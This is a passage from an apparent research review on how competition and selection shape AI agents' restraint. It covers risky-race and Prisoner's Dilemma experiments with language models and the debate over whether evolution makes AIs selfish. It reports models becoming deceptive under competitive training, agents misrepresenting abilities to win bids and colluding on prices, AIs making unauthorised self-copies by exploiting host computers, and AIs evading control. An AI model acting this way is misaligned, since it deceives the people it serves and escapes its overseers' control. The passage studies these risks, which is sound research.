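The restraint at 90% depends partly on which strategies the model leaves out. Suppose a player stays safe for four rounds, makes one unsafe move in the fifth and then returns to safe moves. If the race ends after the fifth round, it wins outright with an 18% risk of a setback. If the race continues, the safe starter copies the unsafe move and draws level. This player averages about 61.3 against a safe starter, more than the 59 it would get by staying safe throughout. GPT-5.2's late strikes in the nuclear games worked in a similar way.

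The protection for safe starters also depends on the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. In Han and colleagues' earlier model, unsafe developers could lose their earnings whether or not they won, so falling slightly behind did not protect them.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. To measure attitudes to risk, the experiment had each person choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, which were that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would influence people's choices.

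Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people made unsafe moves about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The gamble a person chose was almost uncorrelated with how often they made unsafe moves (−0.015 in Pham and colleagues' analysis of the same data). If people had treated unsafe development as the same kind of gamble, those who chose the safest gamble should have been noticeably more restrained.

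Fernández Domingos and Han also ran races with a maximum risk of 10%, in which the unsafe share was 64%. (One caption in the paper reverses the difference.) This comparison is less reliable because they recruited the 10%-risk group later and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60%-risk group and 43% in the 90%-risk group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

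The population model predicted that unsafe play would collapse between 60% and 90%, but it did not. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human data only by making imitation very noisy. In the best-fitting version, a player has a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earns 10 points more, compared with almost 100% in the main version. A model with that much noise can fit the averages without showing that people use any of its four strategies.

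After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. In a simple regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. The effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allowed some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout.

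The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for an effect of falling behind is less robust. When both players' last moves were safe, people who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was significant only when the regression also included the person's first move of the race (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). When people had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again.

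Unsafe moves put people ahead, so someone who tends to be unsafe will often be leading, even if the lead has no effect on what they do next. A better test of the lead's effect would assign it at random, for instance by giving one player a head start.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite the highest. People averaged 56% over the same rounds.

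Pham and colleagues give the unsafe share for five of the models at each maximum risk. The human figures in the last row leave out the first round.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

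The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but not careful enough. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner that is unsafe in 70% of rounds has a 63% chance of losing everything. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level, including 10%, where caution has no benefit.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to what is best for the pair. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%, and its average of 33% unsafe decisions implies that it was mostly safe at 60%. Two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at 10% risk, but much less at 60% and 90%. However, Opus 5 played only against itself and never met a rival that exploited its restraint, so these races can't show how well it would do against a player that starts unsafe.

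People varied far more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns. A model whose average is close to the human average, such as GPT-5.4-nano, may still be a poor stand-in for a group of people.

A sentence in the prompt could change a model's behaviour more than the rules did. Pham and colleagues told the models that they were playing an executive with one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which they tested in addition to the main seven models. In people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to play. The two results aren't directly comparable,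 because the models received the description as an instruction before every move, while the human measure comes from one earlier choice between gambles.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither shows the steady effect of extra competitors that the earlier models predict, although adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

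Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, the pattern reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because players who are often unsafe tend to end up in front, which also complicates the human results.

### Could the models follow the game?

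Because a model can choose a move without understanding its effects, Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the facts of the race.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
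| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The small model got the rules right but usually couldn't use them to keep track of a race. When the researchers gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, its unsafe share rose from 52% to 61%, though the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. In other tests, they told the same race as different stories, and the unsafe share ranged from 0% to about 33% across the stories.

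These scores should not be applied to the seven models in the main comparison, because those models are newer, most are probably far more capable, and Pham and colleagues did not give them the same test. The results still show why an unsafe share alone is weak evidence about an agent's attitude to risk, since an agent that can't calculate the risk of a setback isn't choosing to accept it.

### When the disaster hits everyone

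In the 2026 race, a careful player is safe from its rival's accidents. If accidents harmed both players, restraint would not necessarily increase. Both players would have a reason to prevent accidents, but neither could prevent the other's, so careful players would lose their protection.

Suppose that a winner's setback also wiped out the loser, and that a single draw decided the fate of tied players. At a maximum risk of 90%, a safe starter facing a player who is always unsafe would then expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6. It would expect 6.8 if it were always unsafe too. Mutual unsafe play would therefore become an equilibrium again, whereas under the original rules a player could gain by switching to a safe start.

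Han and colleagues found a similar effect in their model. Sharing the damage made little difference in short races, because a safe developer that falls behind has almost no income to lose. In long races, safe developers have earned some income, so sharing the damage made unsafe development somewhat more common.

Those games give players no way to reduce the shared risk together. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a game that does. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Being fast brings no advantage, but a player can still gain by leaving the others to fill the pool.

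A player who pays a fair share of 20 is left with 20 if the group succeeds. If the other five pay exactly their shares and this player pays nothing, the group misses the target and the player expects to keep 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore at least as good as not paying only when p is 50% or more. Below 50%, the group does best if nobody pays. Above 50%, it does best by reaching exactly 120, but everyone paying nothing is still an equilibrium because no player can reach the target alone.

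Huynh and colleagues ran the game with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid about 20 units whenever there was a risk of disaster, whether it was 10% or 90%. Grok 4.20 paid much more and kept paying after the pool was full. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and the payments protected nobody. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

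The models' restraint therefore looks more like a habit than a response to danger. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. But even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at a 10% risk (about 8 units) and a fair share at 90%. A strongly risk-averse player might pay 20 units even at 10%, so the payments at zero risk are better evidence of habit.

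When players contribute exactly their fair share, a small shortfall by one of them can make the group miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, about 18 in total. In groups where it played with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed 20 each, the pool typically came to 118. Those groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it.

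Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. Everyone in a group faces the same disaster, so the agent that contributes least has the highest expected payoff, unless disaster is certain after a missed target. In a population of six agents that all play together, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk of disaster, the groups that selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random.

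In a population of 30 agents that formed new groups at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. It still favoured Qwen3-235B at 10%, where missing the target does little harm. The result for larger populations also depended on which other models were available and how strongly agents preferred to copy high earners.

At 90%, whether Qwen has the highest payoff depends on the size of the population. In a group that falls short because of one Qwen agent, the expected payoff is 2.2 units for that agent and 2 for each Gemini agent. If those six agents are the whole population, Qwen has the highest payoff. In a larger population, some Gemini agents are in groups that reach the target, where they each keep 20.

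## The argument that natural selection will shape AI agents

In the calculations just described, imitation could only spread a handful of existing models. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to shape AI agents over many generations, each built from the last, and the agents that spread to be selfish.

### Hendrycks's premises

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary, because an army and a retailer want different things and will adapt their agents to suit. Each generation will resemble the one before, because developers copy code, modify old models and reuse training data. Even a model trained from scratch inherits designs that worked in earlier models. Some agents will spread faster than others, because customers buy more of them and rival firms imitate them.

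Many of the traits that help an agent spread, such as accuracy, are harmless, but others are less welcome. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent that is tightly integrated into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in use.

In this account, selection comes from competition among firms and among states. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year. The company stops checking its work, gives it vaguer and larger tasks, and eventually lets it use a bank account and hire people. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind. Armed forces face similar pressure from their enemies.

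Hendrycks cites the shift from rule-based programs to deep learning as evidence that competition already leads developers to trade safety for performance. IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs are more capable and much harder to understand.

By selfishness he means behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over a person's job often is too. Because the definition covers many successful products, the conclusion is easier to reach but less alarming. The alarming version concerns agents that deceive people, resist being switched off or break rules when they can get away with it.

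Hendrycks argues for that version on the grounds that agents with weaker constraints have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and can also break it undetected. In an article for TIME, he similarly argues that a business that steals trade secrets when theft is lucrative and hard to detect will probably outperform its more principled competitors.

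Suppose law-breaking raises an agent's earnings by 5%, and people copy agents in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of law-breakers to law-abiding agents then grows by 5% each generation. If law-breakers start at 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about 94 generations. With a new generation every week, that takes less than two years, and Hendrycks thinks AI generations could become far shorter than a week.

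The 5% figure is an assumption, however. Extra options help an agent only if it uses them well, and an agent that misjudges its chance of being caught may earn less than one that never uses them.

### Cooperation with people and with other AIs

Natural selection produces cooperation as well as selfishness, but Hendrycks thinks most of the mechanisms behind cooperation would fail to protect people from evolved AIs.

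Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Suppose an agent gains 10 a month from trading with a human supplier, and the arrangement would last another 20 months on average. Future trade is then worth 200, so the agent gains more by continuing to trade than by seizing the supplier's assets, which would bring a one-off gain of 100. If the agent learns to make most of the goods itself and trade is worth only 3 a month, future trade is worth 60, and the agent gains more by seizing the assets. Hendrycks expects AIs that are much more capable than people to have little to gain from us, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens.

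Kin selection gives AIs even less reason to help people. In biology, helping a relative tends to spread if the relative's benefit, multiplied by its genetic relatedness to the helper, is greater than what the helper loses. People and AIs share no ancestry, so kin selection would not favor even a small sacrifice by an AI for a person. Hendrycks thinks competition between groups would not favor such sacrifices either, since a group made up only of AIs would eventually outperform one that included people.

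He also considers the hope that more intelligent agents will be more moral. This would require that moral truths exist, that reason can discover them, that they turn out to be good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on them. Each may be true, but he thinks it is foolish to stake the future on all of them being true.

These arguments concern how AIs would treat people, but several of them also suggest that AIs may show restraint toward each other. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity may well develop among AIs, because they would have more to offer each other. Copies of one model are as closely related as two agents can be, so in a population with several models, kin selection could favour a copy that gives up 5 units of a resource to save another copy 6. But Hendrycks also notes that selection between groups makes animals kind to their own group and vicious to others. Two purchasing agents that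 run on rival models might therefore cooperate with their own copies and still strip each other's suppliers of stock.

### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI agents can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody directs the selection.

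They define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. By this standard, a model would remain domesticated even if other AI systems engineered it, as long as people still decided which versions to keep.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if the AIs went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision.

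They also point out that AI development differs from biological evolution in other ways. Firms borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent merge instead of branching. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas most changes in evolution are small and random. An AI that redesigned itself would plan its changes too, so even an AI beyond human control wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly.

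Competition between firms doesn't have to erode safety either. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed failures in Pan Am's security, the airline had to pay large settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as another technology that became safer despite early predictions that competition would make it more dangerous.

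The comparison with aviation is weaker for restraint between rivals. Passengers pay for safety because they are on the plane. A manufacturer that buys a ruthless purchasing agent doesn't suffer when the agent ruins a competitor, and may prefer such an agent for that reason. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have bred some dogs to attack other animals or strangers, and an army could breed AIs for lethality. Domestication can therefore make agents obedient to their owners while making them more aggressive toward everyone else. The pressure for restraint would have to come from regulation or liability instead of from customers.

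Domestication also depends on whether the breeder can see the trait. In the example of the law-breaking agents, suppose that people find and retire a tenth of the law-breakers in each generation. These losses outweigh the 5% advantage, and the ratio of law-breakers to law-abiding agents falls by about 5.5% a generation. But if a new law-breaking variant is better at hiding, so that people catch only 2% of its members, its ratio to the law-abiding agents grows by about 3% a generation under the same inspections.

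In simulations by Eicher (2026), deceptive beliefs could take over a population even when test results correlated strongly (0.8) with the models' true value. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation.

Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness from its selectors, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to increase gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that. Their reply works against a scenario in which harmless agents suddenly start scheming, but less well if agents differ slightly from the start, because inspection can then favour whichever undesirable variants are hardest to detect.

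In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, Ramsey and Tao (2026) reject the emphasis on selfishness altogether, but they still regard uncontrolled AI evolution as a danger. If they are right, showing that breeders can produce docile agents doesn't settle whether selection is safe.

### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both groups agree that the uncontrolled kind is dangerous, but they disagree about how well the comparison with breeding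 fits AI and how near the uncontrolled kind is.

The dispute is partly about who selects. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller and colleagues, who object that the domestication argument assumes central control of selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its model may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

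Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan. An AI that someone has bred for attacks may do great harm, but the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does with an addictive cigarette. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dog, and that this variety makes selfish agents less likely to take over everywhere.

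That last point holds only if the breeders want different things. Firms that buy purchasing agents may differ in size, industry and country, but nearly all of them want low prices and secure supplies. If aggressive agents deliver both, selection will favor aggression even though people at thousands of firms make the choices independently.

They also disagree about how breeding affects control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers select for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect their control over an animal's reproduction. Developers, by contrast, select AIs for intelligence, which may help the AIs deceive people and avoid control.

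Boudry responds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write code and rent servers has ways to use its intelligence against its operators.

The other main dispute is whether AIs will come to control their own copying. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) describes a possible route. An AI could use deception to gain leverage over people, then use that leverage to acquire new abilities, possibly including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. The paper cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. It acknowledges that this self-copying isn't yet a result of evolution.

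Evolution also needs the copies to vary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reported that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation. The experiment supplied the model with the means to run, train and generate text, much as a host cell supplies a virus with the machinery to reproduce. It also found a possible limit on the process, since a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving.

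In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that language models produce text that looks deceptive because they learned from deceptive text written by people. A moth's false eyespots evolved because they helped its ancestors survive, but he argues that a deployed model's deception has no such effect on whether anyone copies the model.

This is in tension with his earlier point that companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If companies do this, a model's future depends partly on whether they notice its deception, and such selection can favour deception that is harder to notice.

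Müller and colleagues also argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary faults, but missing one dangerous dog didn't risk the kind of catastrophe that Müller and colleagues have in mind.

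The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues want complete, central human control over AI reproduction, and argue that the possibility of catastrophe justifies acting before the evidence is certain. Boudry thinks such precaution can do more harm than good, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice, and expects a long contest to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such agents would select for the ones best at escaping, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

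Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when a system is approaching the ecosystem scenario. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can create copies or new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one version to the next;
- whether anything changes those features, such as rewriting or further training;
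- whether some variants do better than others because of rewards, sales, survival or evasion; and
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

If a vendor rewrites an AI purchasing agent's instructions every month and keeps the versions that save the most money, the agent has inheritance, variation and selection, but it does not control its own copying. The disagreement between Boudry and Müller and colleagues is mostly about how much protection this lack of control gives.

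### A market that removes bankrupt agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) shows that selection can produce an unwanted trait even when people control all the copying. The experiment used populations of 20 agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

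Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer carried a fine of 500. In another, errors were free but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent produced cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt drawn at random from the five most profitable survivors.

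Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the altered prompts, without knowing what the market rewarded. The agents didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory, so they couldn't plan for the market.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten populations without payments or bankruptcies, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives the averages.

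| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per task, first round | Tokens per task, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain why the two markets diverged. When errors are fined, an agent needs 80% accuracy to break even, and one with the initial average of 37% loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. When tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and one that uses 309 also goes bankrupt in about five rounds. The average agent in that market still spent 60 more than it earned in the last round, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

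The prompts changed accordingly. In the market with fines, they included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market with token charges, they described the agent as "a silent calculator" and told it to show no reasoning.

### What the neutral control measures

Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% without selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of evolution, separates the two possible sources of such a change:

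Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, such as its accuracy, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. An agent leaves w successors, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w. The average trait of an agent's successors differs from the agent's own by δ. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the effect of imperfect copying.

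In the neutral populations every agent had the same chance of being copied or removed, so the first term was zero on average and any steady trend had to come from the rewriting. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate, and agents with more elaborate prompts tend to show more working and get more answers right. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), so it could be due to chance.

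If the trend is real, selection did not cause all of the improvement from 37% to 94%. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than without selection (p = 0.041). The evidence that selection affected accuracy is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, where accuracy ended 57 percentage points below that of the neutral populations (p = 0.005). Selection lowered accuracy there despite any tendency of the rewriting to raise it.

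Pilgrim and colleagues included the neutral populations partly because Vallinder and Hughes's earlier study of cooperation couldn't separate the effects of selection from those of a bias in how new strategies arose.

### Restraint that nobody pays for

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market put no price on accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right. Biologists call these correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this task because the link was already well known, and they warn that other links may be harder to foresee.

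Restraint could disappear in the same way. Suppose half of a population of purchasing agents check whether an order would leave a rival without parts, and the other half don't. Checking uses tokens, so the checkers are slightly more expensive to run and leave an average of 0.9 successors each, against 1.1 for the rest. The selection term in the Price equation is then −0.05, and the share of checkers falls from 50% to 45% in one generation. After ten generations it is about 12%. This decline doesn't require anyone to intend it, or the agents that don't check to be more hostile than those that do.

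The correlation could also favour restraint. A market that rewards careful work might spread agents that think through the consequences of an order, including those for rivals. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and token use, not restraint, and their agents had no way to harm each other. Their experiment therefore can't show whether restraint would increase or decrease, only that it can change even when the payment rule ignores it.

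A trait can disappear by chance even if it has no link to profit. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. If that founder had lacked an inherited habit of restraint, the whole population could have lost it.

The most direct remedy is to charge for the harm. Suppose that checking costs 50 units an order and that one order in ten would hurt a rival. A fine of 500 units for each harmful order cancels the saving from not checking, if the authorities detect every case. If they detect half, the fine has to be 1,000. It must be higher still if the harmful orders are profitable.

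The cheap, inaccurate agents keep their costs down while giving customers useless answers, so Pilgrim and colleagues compare them to the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes. But no agent was pursuing its own interest, which fits Ramsey and Tao's position that selfishness isn't the source of the danger. The result also fits Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on the criteria people set, although it shows that people can set a criterion without foreseeing what it will select.

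The experiment's customers were unusually tolerant, because they paid for wrong answers. Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that is right 10% of the time, but some kinds of work are harder to check. For example, a company can see at once what its purchasing agent costs to run, but it may never learn that the agent's orders put a competitor out of business.

### Training and self-revision

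Competition can also change agents without selection in a population. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated audiences. The models became more persuasive but less honest.

| Contest | Competitive gain | Change that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
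| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting level. The harmful behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. As in the market that charged for tokens, pressure on one trait changed another. But here training changed the models directly, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues left the model unchanged and altered only which prompts survived.

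In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts. Each agent reflected on its results and rewrote its own instructions. Over time, agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This is a direct loss of restraint, since a false bid takes work from an honest rival. The change happened without copying the winners or removing the losers. Unlike the arithmetic agents, the bidders could learn from their results and plan accordingly.

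Self-revision raises a problem for the domestication argument. A company may select a docile agent and keep full control over copying, yet the agent can revise itself and become less docile while in use. The company then selects among agents that competition has already changed. If it renews the agents that win the most contracts, it will also preserve any deception that helped them win.

Revising agents' strategic guidance can also teach rivals to hold back. In Tian (2026), another language model wrote guidance for two agents in a simulated market and improved it over time. The agents learned to coordinate their prices and stopped undercutting each other, at their customers' expense.

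## Language models in repeated cooperation games under selection

The arithmetic agents that Pilgrim and colleagues selected could not harm each other. Testing whether selection favours restraint requires a game in which agents can do harm, and most researchers use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points for the player choosing the row.

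| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the rival does, so restraint can pay only if the players may meet again.

### Reciprocity and the chance of another round

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game against each other. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, did better than far more elaborate programs. The safe starter in the race game follows the same rule. Tit-for-tat did well because both sides scored well in its matches. It never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has, so a developer who kept only the agents that beat their opponents would discard it.

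Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two players who both use tit-for-tat expect 3/(1 − δ) points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A cleverer exploiter defects only in every other round. It gets 5 points, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 5 again, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperating is at least as good as this if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium only if the match is at least two-thirds likely to continue after each round. A harsher rule called grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a single defection, needs a probability of only one half, but it can't recover from a misunderstanding.

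The next table gives the average points per match when the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection. The last column gives the share of the population that must play tit-for-tat before it starts to spread.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Two tit-for-tat players | Tit-for-tat against a defector | Defector against tit-for-tat | Two defectors | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
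| 10% | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 6% |
| 25% | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 75% | 4 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.3 | Never spreads |

When matches usually continue, this game has one peaceful equilibrium and one hostile one, like the holding and striking game. But here a small minority of reciprocators is enough to tip the population toward peace. When matches usually end immediately, defectors do better than reciprocators in every mixture of the two.

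### Shorter matches

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested language models at these same three settings. Each population had 24 agents, starting with two copies each of ten hand-written programs and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and the models knew the payoffs and the chance that the match would end. Between phases, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score per move relative to the average strategy's, rounded the result, and adjusted the total back to 24. The table gives the number of copies in the last phase for the newer of the two pairs of models they tried.

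| Chance of ending | GPT-4o-mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 2% | 0 | 16 |

When the chance of the match ending after each round was 75%, GPT-4o-mini and tit-for-tat died out by the third phase. The only survivors were Gemini and eight copies of suspicious tit-for-tat, a version that defects in the first round. Gemini had almost stopped cooperating, which is the right choice when the chance of another round (δ) is only 0.25. In a sample of the models' explanations for their moves at this setting, Gemini mentioned the likely end of the match in 146 of 148 cases and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75% chance and still recommended cooperating to build trust.

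By winning, the Gemini agents eliminated the agents they had been exploiting. In a population of Gemini agents and suspicious reciprocators, agents defect nearly all the time and each scores about 1 point per move, a third of what each would score if both players cooperated.

At 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance point between cooperation and exploitation, but their rounding rule explains some of the stability. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, or 13% below it to lose one, so smaller advantages could not accumulate.

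A final tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, began with four copies each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a player that moved at random, and a program that tried to infer its opponent's rule. The random player died out. The inferring program and Gemini ended with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three. All three language models cooperated in more than 90% of their moves, but in the round after a rival exploited them, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude was the most forgiving model yet finished ahead of GPT-4o-mini, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain who fell behind. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies may be luck.

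### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

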